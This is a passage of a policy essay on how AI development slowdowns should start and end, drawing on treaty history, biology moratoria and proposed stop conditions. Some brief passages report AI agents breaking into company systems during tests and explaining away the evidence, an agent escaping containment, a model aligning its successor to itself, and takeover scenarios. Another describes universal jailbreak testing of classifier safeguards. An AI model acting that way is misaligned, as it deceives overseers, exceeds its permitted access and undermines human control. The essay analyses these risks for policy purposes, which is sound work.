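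The windfall argument does not depend on Bostrom's ethics. People who give great weight to future generations would pause for longer, but they would still want to spend the time where it makes AI safest. The argument does depend on the windfall being real. Researchers plausibly learn more from the actual system than from its predecessors, but the rates of 70% and 25% are assumptions. The argument also requires that people can study AGI safely. If AGI can deceive its testers or escape from them, the months after its arrival have a high state hazard, and a pause that begins then is too late.

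Bostrom's pause also has to cover both sales to customers and development beyond AGI, because the windfall helps only if the company stops at AGI and studies the system it has.

### The surgical pause

Some supporters of a slowdown had reached a similar conclusion in 2023, the year an open letter called for a six-month pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4. *Pause For Thought* describes a debate in which nobody defended the simple six-month pause. Most people expected companies to need more than six months to prepare for their next big training run anyway, so a pause on training runs might not have stopped anything.

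The surgical pause was meant to make better use of the same months by starting just before AI becomes dangerous and ending just before a less careful rival catches up. In Alexander's example, the West is about to create dangerous AI and China is two years behind, so the West pauses for slightly less than two years. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) gives a similar rule, under which a pause must begin before the risk exceeds an agreed ceiling, last long enough to make later development safe, and end before the lead runs out.

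Alexander notes an obvious problem with a surgical pause, which is that people may not know when they are on the verge of dangerous AI or how large the lead is. Supporters suggest being very conservative about both. But being conservative about the danger means pausing before it looks close, so the surgical pause begins to resemble the early slowdown it was meant to replace.

The case for waiting has also weakened since 2023. Back then, researchers could reasonably say that existing models were too weak to teach them much about dangerous AI. By the summer of 2026, they had models that broke into real companies during tests and explained away the evidence that they were doing so. This gave alignment researchers much more relevant behaviour to study, though it doesn't prove that AI had entered the critical window.

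### The case for starting early

A government that plans to start a slowdown later may change its mind and never start. The AI Futures Project points out that an early slowdown sets a precedent that makes later ones easier. Starting early also lets inspectors make their first mistakes while AI is still fairly weak.

AI could also pass the threshold before anyone notices. The AI Futures Project used METR's task lengths to forecast the Automated Coder milestone, but later said this method had huge weaknesses. It is unclear what task length corresponds to the milestone, or whether any finite length does. A government that waited for a particular task length before starting a slowdown could therefore start after AI had passed the milestone.

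Even with a perfect measurement, a slowdown can take effect too late. Suppose, as in the earlier example of a slow condition, that it takes six months to collect the evidence, decide and bring the limits into force. If AI advances one point a month, a slowdown triggered at 20 takes effect at 26, when AI leaves the window. To take effect at 20, it has to be triggered at 14. If AI speeds up its own development to two points a month, the trigger has to be at 8, and the window lasts only three months. The surgical pause requires the most precise timing, and this speedup makes precise timing harder.

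Starting too early is also less of a problem than the halt at 10 suggests, as long as the slowdown continues through the window. Half speed from 17 to 26 still gives 12 months in the window, but adds three months of delay before it. Starting at 23 gives only nine months in the window. If the limits start at 17 and expire after six months, however, they end just as AI enters the window, which then lasts its usual six months, or four if AI catches up fully.

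However, a long slowdown accumulates more overhang and delays the benefits of AI for longer. An early start may also use up a country's lead over its rivals, although the AI Futures Project thinks that time to improve security could make up for this.

The group also compared several start dates for its limits on computing power. It concludes that an earlier start lengthens the time before the Automated Coder but adds less to the time after it. Whether an earlier start is better depends on which period is more dangerous. Someone who mainly fears the rapid progress after the Automated Coder would probably want more of the delay to come in that period.

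The choice of limit can solve part of this problem. According to the group, limits set as fixed shares of computing power gain most of their time at fairly low levels of capability, whereas the group wants to gain it at higher levels. A rule that companies may use only older models for AI research allows faster progress early on and slows it more later. Such a rule could start today and still produce much of its delay near the window. A government that can't tell where the window begins might do better with this kind of limit than with a more exact start date.

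### Starting gently or stopping at once

An early slowdown doesn't have to be strict. Felipecalerof considers a weak version that governments could tighten or loosen as evidence arrives, and that legislatures might also pass more easily. The AI Futures Project suggests a trial in which companies devote between 5% and 20% of their computing power to safety research. Such a trial would probably leave only a small overhang.

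The main objection is that a government with the power to slow AI may use it when something else would work better. Felipecalerof compares this power to a hammer and gives this risk as a reason to wait until the need is clear. The objection is stronger against a broad power to halt development than against a narrow trial with an expiry date. But a trial that expires before AI reaches the window leaves no restrictions in force when they matter, so the rules also need a condition for renewal or tightening.

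A gentle slowdown isn't always enough. Felipecalerof thinks that a full pause could still be right in several situations:

- Harm rises suddenly at some level of capability, so even slow movement could carry AI past it.
- Researchers can prepare almost as well with weaker models, so little is lost by stopping early.
- There are no good warning signs of where dangerous capabilities begin.
- Preparation takes so long that only a complete stop would give enough time.

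People who expect a sudden loss of control often hold several of these beliefs at once, and for them an early pause is consistent with the idea of a critical window. Felipecalerof's preference for slow movement makes sense if the danger grows gradually and gives warning. The 2026 incidents are some evidence that it would give warning, since many of the failures did limited damage, but they provide little evidence about whether the most dangerous capabilities will appear gradually.

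## Ending on a date, by vote or by withdrawal: treaties and earlier moratoria

An expiry date is the simplest way to end a slowdown. A government that doubts the danger may accept limits for two years even if it would refuse open-ended ones, and companies can plan around the date. Finke also sees a fixed period as a possible stopgap while people work out a better condition for ending the slowdown.

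### What companies do as the date approaches

Finke warns that if developers are confident nobody will renew the limits, they can spend the last months preparing. They could order chips, store training data and design the next model, then start training as soon as the limits lapse. A cap on training compute doesn't forbid these preparations. The drafters might have to add rules against them, which would make the agreement harder to enforce.

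Companies may prepare for the limits to end even when renewal is likely. Suppose preparation costs a company $1 billion and earns it $5 billion if the limits end on time, but nothing if governments renew them. Preparing is then profitable on average whenever the chance of expiry is above 20%. A company that has spent the money also has a strong reason to lobby against renewal, and because the date is known, it can plan when to lobby. Supporters of the limits can campaign around the same date.

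A longer fixed period also leaves a larger overhang. At the rate of chip improvement that PauseAI quotes, the same money would buy about four times as much computing performance after five years and about seven times as much after seven years.

PauseAI also warns that if a pause has a fixed end date, less careful companies could catch up while the leaders wait, and all of them would be free to build what they like when it ends. It thinks a pause that ends only when developers can prove safety avoids this, but that is true only if newcomers have to meet the same standard as the leaders.

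### The six months of 2023

The best-known proposal with a stated length is the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter that now has more than 31,000 signatures. The signatories asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. The labs and independent experts were to use the pause to write shared, externally audited safety protocols, which would ensure that any system following them was "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

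The letter set a minimum of six months but had no rule for what would happen if the protocols weren't ready by then. A lab could have read the letter as a commitment to wait for them or as permission to resume in late September.

Nine days after the letter, the institute published *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI Experiments* (2023). In it, the institute conceded that the wider governance measures it wanted "will undoubtedly take longer than 6 months", and hoped the pause would create the political will for them. It also argued that six months was too short for other countries to catch up. That argument gives a lab a good reason to agree to six months, but it has nothing to do with how long it takes to make AI safe.

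When the six months had passed, the institute's director, Anthony Aguirre, complained in *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) that companies were still rushing to build more powerful systems with "no robust solutions to make them safe". The psychologist Gary Marcus, who had signed the letter, added that no new laws had passed, although the EU had strengthened its draft AI law and the US Congress had held hearings. The labs never paused, so we can't tell from this what a real pause would have achieved. Researchers and officials might have worked faster with a deadline. But a pause with a firm end in September would have let the labs resume whether or not that work had sped up.

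The institute later dropped the time limit. Its 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a ban that lasts at least until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable.

### How treaties end

Finke surveyed how arms-control and environmental treaties end. None of them has criteria for ending once its goal is achieved. They mainly regulate what happens when a country wants to leave before then.

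One likely reason is that many of these goals have no end point. The ban on biological weapons, for example, is meant to be permanent. Most supporters of an AI slowdown want frontier development to resume eventually, so they need a kind of clause that these treaties don't have.

The table shows the terms of four of them.

| Treaty | Subject | Duration | Notice for leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), 1991 | US and Soviet nuclear launchers and warheads | 15 years, with a possible five-year extension | Six months |
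| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Size and guns of warships | At least about 14 years | Two years, after which the treaty ends for everyone |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Spread of nuclear weapons | 25 years at first | Three months |
| Vienna Convention, 1985 | Research and cooperation to protect the ozone layer | No end date | One year, after the first four years |

Finke gives six months' notice for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but Article X of the treaty sets three.

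None of the fixed periods ended because the danger had passed. The Soviet Union collapsed before START's 15 years were up, and the United States and Russia replaced the treaty with other agreements. The last, New START, ran for ten years, and the two countries extended it by five. Russia suspended its participation before the extension ended, accusing the United States of breaking the treaty. Both countries still had nuclear weapons when New START expired.

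The Washington Naval Treaty resembles a limit on AI in that it set numerical limits on ships nobody had built yet. Several countries violated it, some only in spirit and others outright. Japan gave notice of withdrawal in 1934, and the treaty ended two years later with the naval rivalry unresolved.

An agreement with an end date can also become permanent. The parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty met in 1995, when its initial 25-year term ended, and extended it indefinitely. A country that accepts a short AI slowdown because it has an end date should therefore check who can extend it and by what majority.

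### What a withdrawal clause does

START, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and several other treaties let a country leave if "extraordinary events" connected with the treaty's subject have endangered its supreme interests. In practice the country decides for itself whether this has happened. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. President George W. Bush said the treaty hindered the country's defense against missile attacks by terrorists or rogue states.

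Having to give a reason can still cause trouble for a country that leaves. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1993, changed its mind before the notice period ended, and announced it again in 2003, citing a hostile American policy. Many countries still don't recognise the withdrawal, and some, including the United States, consider North Korea to be violating the treaty. The first attempt shows how a notice period gives other countries time to negotiate before an exit takes effect.

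A country could still leave a treaty that had no withdrawal clause. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (not the Vienna Convention on ozone), a country can leave any treaty if all the other parties consent. It can also leave a treaty without a clause if the parties intended to allow withdrawal or if the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. A fundamental and unforeseen change of circumstances can also justify leaving, but only under strict conditions. Finke thinks it could count as such a change if a country outside the agreement gained a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members. The members might well disagree about that, and a withdrawal clause would at least give them a procedure.

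### Finke's recommended agreement

Finke recommends an agreement that lasts five years. During that time, the signatories set up an organisation that proposes the conditions for relaxing the limits. The conditions must deal with catastrophic misuse, catastrophic changes to society, and AI that escapes human control. The signatories then have to accept the conditions. If they can't agree after five years, they may extend the agreement by two years or let it end. Any country may withdraw because of extraordinary events if it gives four months' notice.

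Finke gives the signatories the final decision because he expects some of them to fear AI more than others, and requiring them all to agree protects against conditions that are too lax or too strict. But this also gives each of them a veto. He assumes the members would be the NATO states and China, 33 countries in total. If each independently had a 98% chance of accepting the proposed conditions, all 33 would accept them only about half the time. The real odds are probably better because allies often decide together. Finke suggests that the agreement of a chosen subset of countries could be enough if unanimity looks too unlikely.

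Under this plan, a deadlock favours a country that wants the limits gone. It can reject every proposed condition, refuse the extension and wait for the agreement to expire. Finke doesn't say what happens if the signatories use the two extra years and still can't agree. Anyone who thinks that ending too early is by far the worse error should want the limits to stay in force by default when the signatories can't agree.

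Finke bases the four months' notice on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement, previously far behind, has bought enough chips to train a model at the permitted limit and is starting to build a data centre for them. The signatories need to be free of the limits before that country catches up. Finke assumes that the limit is roughly what a single American data centre contributes to a frontier training run today. The fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale data centre takes 12 months, but the fastest completed frontier facility took about four, so he chooses four. This is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of the notice periods in 86 international agreements that Koremenos and Nau compared in 2010.

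The figure assumes that a signatory detects the construction at once. If it needs two months to detect it and one to decide, it is still bound for three months after the data centre opens. But the rival has to train a model after the building is finished, which gives the signatory more time. Finke notes that monitoring large computing clusters could reveal the rival's plans earlier, which would allow a longer notice period. Faster construction would require a shorter one.

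Four months' notice suits the country that leaves better than those that stay, which have only that time to persuade it to remain or prepare for a race. If no outside country could realistically develop frontier AI, Finke would omit the withdrawal clause. He bases this partly on the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty, but any member could end that treaty for everyone without giving a reason, so it is an odd model for an agreement without an exit. The treaty instead offered a long minimum term and a long notice period.

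### When a deadlock keeps the limits: commercial whaling

The moratorium on commercial whaling continues by default, a provision Finke's plan lacks. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to set all commercial catch limits to zero from the 1985–86 seasons. Its members also promised to assess the effect on whale stocks by 1990 and then consider other limits. The 1990 deadline applied only to the review, and the zero limits would stay unless three-quarters of the votes favored a change.

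The original worry was that hunting would wipe out the whales. The commission's scientists developed a method for calculating how many whales hunters could safely take from a stock, and the commission accepted it in 1994. But the members never agreed on how to supervise the hunts, and many had come to oppose commercial whaling however many whales there were. Catch limits therefore stayed at zero for both recovering and endangered stocks. Norway, which had formally objected to the moratorium, resumed commercial whaling in 1993, and Japan left the commission in 2019 to do the same.

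The same could happen to an AI slowdown whose members want it for different reasons. If researchers solved the safety problem, members who had joined to protect jobs could still block an end to the limits, and the others would have to accept this or leave.

### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1979

The Future of Life Institute cited a moratorium in biology as a precedent for its proposed six-month pause. In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and insert it into bacteria. They mostly used *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut, and some feared creating a bacterium that would spread cancer genes or resist antibiotics.

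In July 1974 a committee of eleven scientists asked colleagues around the world to voluntarily stop two types of recombinant DNA experiment (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*). One would give bacteria new antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. The committee acknowledged that its concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

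Its letter has two versions of the stop condition. Near the start, scientists are to wait until the hazards "have been better evaluated" or until adequate methods exist to keep the molecules from spreading. At the end, they are to wait until "attempts have been made to evaluate the hazards" and there is some resolution of the open questions. The second version is weaker, because someone can attempt an evaluation and learn very little.

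According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, every scientist complied with the pause. In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California to decide whether to end it. They concluded, though not unanimously, that most of the work should go ahead if laboratories kept the organisms from escaping, with stricter containment for riskier experiments. They still wanted to defer experiments with DNA from highly dangerous microbes, with toxin genes, and with more than ten litres of any culture that could make harmful products.

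The hazards had not become much clearer in the seven months since the letter. According to the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, little was known about how long laboratory bacteria survive in the outside world, and nothing about whether bacteria carrying DNA from higher organisms could infect animals or people. But the outlook for containment had improved, because participants realised that they could breed bacteria that hardly multiply outside the laboratory. They expected these bacteria to make the experiments safer by many orders of magnitude.

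So the scientists relied mainly on the second half of the first condition, the methods for preventing spread. Even those methods were partly a forecast, because the safest bacteria did not exist yet. The scientists sensibly made some of the riskier experiments wait for the new bacteria.

On 23 June 1976, the National Institutes of Health, which funded most of the research, issued guidelines that were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations and still prohibited some experiments (NIH 1976). NIH described the hazards as "difficult to evaluate", so the original worry was still unresolved almost two years after the letter. But the guidelines did set a measurable standard for certain experiments, requiring laboratories to use bacteria so weak that only about one in 100 million would survive outside.

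The timing had more to do with politics than with new evidence. Fredrickson, who was director of NIH at the time, recalls in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that the voluntary agreements were "losing their hold on the scientists" and that some communities threatened to regulate or ban the research themselves. He therefore issued the guidelines without waiting for the environmental impact statement that critics said the law required. The final statement came 16 months later. This suggests that a voluntary pause may hold for only a year or two before its members start to leave, whether or not anyone has met the stop condition.

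The evidence arrived after the research had resumed. Fredrickson writes that within six months the guidelines clearly needed revision. The molecular biologists who drafted them had not consulted enough experts on infection, who better understood how unlikely the laboratory strain of *E. coli* was to cause an epidemic. But NIH had included no procedure for changing the rules, and they stayed almost unchanged for two and a half years. The revised version that took effect in January 1979 exempted many experiments that NIH now judged harmless, reduced containment for others and allowed for the eventual end of the rules.

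By then no experiment with *E. coli* had produced harmful effects, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*, which adds that three decades of research have not accidentally created a new epidemic pathogen. This record doesn't show whether the containment worked or was unnecessary. Talbot (1983) still called the risks hypothetical in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*.

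The case is encouraging for people who want to end an AI slowdown before they fully understand the danger, because containment allowed scientists to learn safely. But weakened bacteria don't search for gaps in a laboratory's defences, and the agent behind OpenAI's September halt found one, so AI developers would need much stronger evidence that their containment holds.

### Gain-of-function research, 2014 to 2017

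Gain-of-function research gives a microbe new or stronger abilities, such as spreading more easily or causing worse disease. Supporters hope to learn how dangerous viruses evolve, while critics fear that a modified virus could escape and start a pandemic. On 17 October 2014, after safety incidents at its own laboratories, the U.S. government paused funding for some of this research on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses (U.S. government, 2014).

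The pause was to last until a broad deliberation produced a new policy. The Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Potential Risks and Benefits of Gain-of-Function Research* (2015) describes a one-year process, but the deliberation took more than three years. In January 2017 the government published guidance that let an agency lift its pause once it adopted a suitable procedure for reviewing proposals. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) adopted one on 19 December 2017. NIH removed its pause the same day, as it announced in *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017).

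This stop condition was clear because anyone could check whether the department had a review procedure. The government met it without having to show that the research had become safer or that its benefits exceeded its risks.

The disagreement continued after the pause ended. Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research* reported that the pause had stopped 21 projects and that critics still thought such work risked a catastrophic pandemic. Experts interviewed for CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* welcomed the procedure, but some said it left key questions open, such as how to publish the results responsibly. The Congressional Research Service (2025) still found scientists divided over whether the research leads to useful medicines or whether safer methods, such as computer modelling, would work as well. In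 May 2025 President Trump ordered a new suspension of federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until officials had written another policy.

### Adopting a rule and reducing a risk

The review procedure could still have made the research safer, though how much depends on what the reviewers change or refuse. Experts from several fields examine a risky proposal before HHS funds it, and they can recommend changes to the experiments or extra precautions. HHS listed three projects that had gone through this review, including two that the pause had stopped.

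Suppose there are 20 projects, and each has a 0.1% chance a year of causing an escape. The total risk is about 2% a year before the pause and zero while all of them are stopped. The government then adopts a review procedure and lifts the pause:

- If the reviewers approve everything unchanged, the risk returns to 2%.
- If they refuse five projects, it is 1.5%.
- If they approve all 20 but require precautions that halve the risk of each, it is 1%.
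- If those precautions make the field respectable again and the number of projects doubles to 40, the risk is back at 2%.

The government has adopted the same procedure in all four cases. Under the invented numbers, ending a pause raises the risk even if the new rule works well. Even with a rule in place, officials have to decide whether the remaining risk is worth accepting.

If a moratorium ends when a rule is adopted, lawmakers can meet that condition in a reasonable time, and scientists don't have to agree. The rule can also include a physical standard, as the recombinant DNA guidelines did with the survival rate of bacteria. But people who want to resume the work have an interest in getting a rule adopted quickly, and even a weak rule would meet the condition.

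An AI slowdown that ends when a country passes a licensing law could end before anyone knows whether the law is enforced. Its drafters could require the law to have been in force for a year, and an independent body to have tested the inspectors by planting violations for them to find. They could also require the regulator to show that it has refused or changed some training runs, but a regulator that approves every application might be doing its job properly if all of them are safe. Planted violations are the better test because the independent body knows what the inspectors should have found.

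## Ending when AI development is judged safe

Many supporters of a long slowdown would end it when AI development has become safe, however long that takes and whatever rules governments have adopted by then. Of the possible stop conditions, this one most directly addresses their concern about safety. But researchers disagree about how dangerous frontier AI is today, so they will probably also disagree about when the danger has passed, and someone will have to decide whether the condition has been met.

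### Three versions of the condition

PauseAI wants a broad technical and democratic consensus on safety. PauseAI (2024) proposes that all UN member states set up an agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to approve large training runs one at a time. The agency would allow a general model more powerful than GPT-4 only if its safety "can be guaranteed" and it is under strong democratic control. Under this proposal, nobody should ever train such a model if researchers never solve alignment.

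Under this plan the agency decides, and the pause would probably end one approval at a time. But PauseAI's different wordings could lead to different decisions. If most experts agreed that a model was safe but nobody could guarantee it, an agency that waits for consensus would approve the model, while one that requires a guarantee would refuse.

The *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025 calls for a ban only on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. It says the ban should not be lifted before there is strong public buy-in and broad scientific consensus that superintelligence will be developed safely and controllably. These are minimum requirements, so a government could keep the ban even after both were met.

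The signatories didn't say who would judge when AI development is safe, and they seem to have different standards. In *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), Stuart Russell describes the statement as a proposal to require "adequate safety measures". The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio wants systems that are "fundamentally incapable of harming people", whether through misalignment or misuse. Bengio's standard is much higher, since a system can have adequate safety measures and still harm someone.

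Public buy-in may be easier to measure, since pollsters can ask about it, but their results can be read in different ways. In the Future of Life Institute's own US poll, 64% thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported today's unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. But people who reject unregulated development can still want their country to build superintelligence first, under some rules. If a poll could end the ban, both sides would fight over the wording of the question. The drafters would also have to decide which countries' public opinion counts.

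The most detailed version comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted an agreement that bans training runs above 10^24 operations and restricts research that would make general AI more capable. They expect that the halt could last for decades, and suggest four conditions for lifting it:

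- Alignment researchers have a record, several years long, of solving problems in their field.
- There is an established consensus that the methods for aligning superintelligence work.
- Strong controls prevent misuse and the spread of dangerous AI.
- A globally monitored project develops AI with due caution.

World leaders could add others, such as a solution to unemployment or to the concentration of power.

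An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. Scher and colleagues want few parties to have a say in changing the agreement, so that it stays flexible. The council would presumably also decide whether the conditions for ending the halt have been met. If it does, a scientific consensus would inform its decision but couldn't end the halt by itself. The halt could also end for a reason unrelated to safety. Scher and colleagues concede that leaders may one day have to weigh the risk that a secret project builds superintelligence against the risk of ending the agreement and building it themselves.

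### Finding out what experts think

All three proposals rely at least partly on expert consensus, which is a long way off. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of respondents from top AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform humans on all tasks. Drafters could require this share to fall below, say, 5%. But the result would depend on who takes the survey. Employees of AI companies know frontier models best but also have the most to gain from building stronger ones.

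In *Pause World*, Elmore argues that a pause would help a legitimate consensus form. She thinks the people developing AI already nearly agree, but they all work for the industry or depend on it. Academics elsewhere can't keep up, because the models they study are usually at least a year old by the time their papers pass peer review. If frontier development paused, independent researchers could catch up. This is an advantage over conditions that a pause makes harder to meet. However, the researchers might agree that nobody knows how to align stronger models, and Elmore leaves open whether alignment is possible at all.

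Finke considers a council of safety experts that meets regularly and has to approve any relaxation of the limits. Its members could estimate how likely AI is to cause human extinction over the next 25 years, with and without the limits. The sensible rule would be to lift the limits once they no longer make extinction much less likely. Finke's paper states this comparison backwards, apparently by mistake. A government might still reject the council's judgment because it worries more about unemployment than about rogue AI, or because it is more or less cautious than the council. Some governments might refuse to join an agreement that gave experts this power.

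The council could instead judge solutions to a fixed list of problems, like the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. Experts can more easily agree that someone has solved a stated problem than that AI is safe in general. But they would have to write the list at the start, when they understand the dangers least. Finke also suggests surveying American and Chinese experts about the main risks and the best ways to address them. He expects their answers to conflict at first and to converge as the risks become clearer.

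Government AI safety institutes could also judge when development is safe. Under the treaty described in the Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out*, a pause begins when these institutes judge the risks unacceptable. They could presumably end it by finding the risks acceptable again. Using them would save time because they already exist, but a government that wanted the pause to end could pressure its own institute.

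### Whether anyone can prove safety

Dean Ball, who signed the July 2026 letter, had opposed the superintelligence statement the year before. Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* reports that Ball would have stayed silent about a call never to build superintelligence, but objected to a ban "until proven safe" because he couldn't see how research could continue under it in practice. He also feared the ban would require a global organisation with practically unchecked power. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo was surprised, since he had assumed the clause about ending the ban was there to win over people like Ball.

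The signatories ask for consensus, so Ball's paraphrase is stricter than their text. Mowshowitz, who signed it, doesn't think anyone can ever prove a superintelligence safe. He would accept reducing the risk to an acceptable level, as people do with most other things, because never building superintelligence also has large downsides. This condition is easier to meet, but someone has to decide what level is acceptable.

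A government that wants to lift a ban on superintelligence will have to define "safe", just as someone has to define "child" before inspectors can enforce a ban on child labour. Tegmark replied to Ball that people were right to demand a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". That is a good defence of signing a statement before its terms are defined.

Some researchers hope for mathematical proof of safety. Finke takes a 2023 agenda by Tegmark and Steve Omohundro as representative. Researchers would first use interpretability techniques, which reveal what happens inside a model, to extract the algorithm it has learned. They would then write the safety requirements in a formal language and prove that the algorithm satisfies them. Such a proof might rule out harmful output or put an upper limit on its probability. The slowdown could end once developers can do this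 for systems that offer a large share of the economic benefit of unrestricted AI.

A computer can check a formal proof, so rival governments could accept the result without trusting each other. They would still have to agree on the requirements that the proof must meet. A proof covers only the harms defined in those requirements, and a forbidden chemical formula is much easier to define than manipulation or a gradual loss of human control.

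Finke also describes the less demanding goal of explaining a model completely without proving anything about it. Researchers would list every concept, or "feature", that the model uses and establish when each one arises. The slowdown could end once such a list explains the outputs of a model above a set level of capability. Most interpretability researchers take this approach, but they have no agreed test for when a list is complete. A list that explains 99% of a model's outputs might miss the rare harmful ones.

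### Timed attacks on a model

A test in which people attack a model for a fixed time is closer to practical use, because companies already run such tests. Finke bases this condition on *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), although his paper credits it to Zou and colleagues. Sharma and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, protected a model with filters that block dangerous questions and answers. They invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a strategy that gets round the safeguards on nearly every question in a field.

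The testers had to get answers to ten questions related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They spent over 3,000 hours trying, and the best estimate is about 4,700. Nobody got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unprotected model gives, though some testers extracted harmful information.

One report looked like a universal jailbreak at first but actually exploited a fault in how the filters had been installed. A stop condition would therefore have to cover the whole system customers use. The filters in this test also refused many more requests than later versions did. Since a model that refuses everything would pass, Finke's condition also requires a minimum level of capability, which someone would have to measure with the filters on.

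The good result didn't last. Finke reports that in a challenge open to anyone, several people found strategies within five days that worked on every test question.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested the earlier design again, along with three newer ones. They counted an attack as a serious weakness if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight questions.

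| System | Amount of testing | Serious weaknesses | Attacks that worked on all eight questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 695,000 queries | 13 | 4 |
| First redesign | 226,000 queries | 2 | 1 |
| Cheaper redesign | 569,000 queries | 5 | None in the main test, but experts outside it found some |
| Final version | Over 1,700 hours | Lowest rate of the four | None |

The comparison is rough because the researchers changed the questions and rewards between tests, and two weaknesses are too few to show that the first redesign was better than the earlier design. But the final version is clearly more practical, because it flags only 0.05% of ordinary traffic, compared with 0.38% in the first study.

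Even if no attack succeeds during testing, considerable uncertainty remains about how often attacks would succeed. Suppose attackers succeed at random, at an average rate of λ times per hour. The chance that they never succeed in n hours is e^(−λn), which falls to 5% when λn is about 3. After 3,000 hours without a success, the rate could therefore be as high as one success per 1,000 hours, and after 1,700 hours, as high as one per 570 hours.

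Criminals who spend 100,000 hours a year attacking the model would succeed 100 times a year at the lower of those rates and about 175 times at the higher. To be 95% confident that criminals will succeed less than once a year on average, testers would need about 300,000 hours without a success, assuming criminals are no better than the testers. The experts who broke the cheaper redesign used automated tools and a lot of effort, and determined criminals could do the same.

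The tests also measure only how well a model resists misuse, not whether an AI agent will break into other systems while carrying out an ordinary task, as agents did in 2026.

### A cap on assessed risk

The AI Futures Project's cap on assessed risk lets a company make its models more capable as long as outsiders estimate that the danger is below a set level. The government does not need to separately announce that AI is safe, because the limits loosen whenever a company can show its next step is safe enough.

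The government would appoint several assessors and give each the same access as a company employee. Each assessor would estimate the risk from a company's operations over a specific future period, because a single failure might be irreversible. The government would then take a weighted average of the estimates, using the same weights for every company.

Suppose three assessors put a company's risk for the next month at 0.2%, 0.5% and 3%, and the cap is 1%. With equal weights, the average is about 1.2%, so the company has to hold back. If the most worried assessor gets half the weight of each of the others, the average falls to about 0.9% and the company may go ahead. The choice of assessors and weights can therefore matter as much as the cap.

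The cap of 1% a month comes from the group's rough example, which allows a 40% chance of an AI takeover in the 18 months after the Automated Coder. With three companies at the frontier, those 18 months contain 54 company-months. If the risk r is the same in each, then (1 − r)^54 = 0.6, so r is about 0.94%, which rounds to 1%.

This calculation uses the time AI development would take at full speed. If the limits doubled that time to 36 months, each company could incur only about 0.47% risk a month to keep the total risk the same. The group also notes that the early months may be less dangerous than the later ones. If so, the highest monthly cap would have to be above the average.

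The AI Futures Project calls its example threshold, a risk of 1% a month, "enormously high". The US aviation regulator allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight hour. The threshold is about 14,000 times as high per hour, and the failure would be far worse than a plane crash. The group chose it as the level of risk the United States might achieve by itself while staying ahead of China, so a company below the threshold would not be safe in any ordinary sense.

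Unlike a limit on computing power, a cap directly rewards companies for reducing the danger. If a company catches a model trying to align the next model to itself, the best response is to stop using that model until there is a good remedy. A cap gives the company a reason to do this and to choose a safer design even if it costs more to run.

However, the estimates are subjective and hard to check. Whether the true risk is 1% or 0.1% a month, a company will most likely go years without a catastrophe, so experience would not reveal which assessors were wrong by a factor of ten until it was too late. METR's existing risk report on AI companies avoids numerical estimates.

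It is also hard to define when an AI takeover has happened. The threshold could be when a company's chief executive can no longer switch off its data centre, or only when a billion people are dead. The AI Futures Project prefers earlier signs, because governments may have lost the power to intervene by the time later ones appear, but it admits that the earlier signs are still somewhat vague.

AI companies would also press the assessors to find their models safe, and the group thinks it is hard to build an institution that can resist this. A government could press assessors to punish a company it dislikes, and the company would struggle to prove that the judgment was biased. With fixed shares of computing power, the same rule applies to every company, and breaches are easier to prove. The group worries that a badly run cap could displace such rules, which are harder to game, and that assessments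 of near-term risk would give companies too little reason to do long-term alignment research.

A government could ask for a safety case, which is an argument rather than a number, and let a company begin a frontier training run only after outsiders accept it. In September, OpenAI discovered only during training that its safety case rested on a false assumption. Outsiders would have to challenge such assumptions before accepting a safety case, and ask what the company will do if the new model is more capable than expected. Finke encourages companies to develop their existing conditions for releasing a model into conditions sufficient for relaxing an international agreement.

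### A period without incidents

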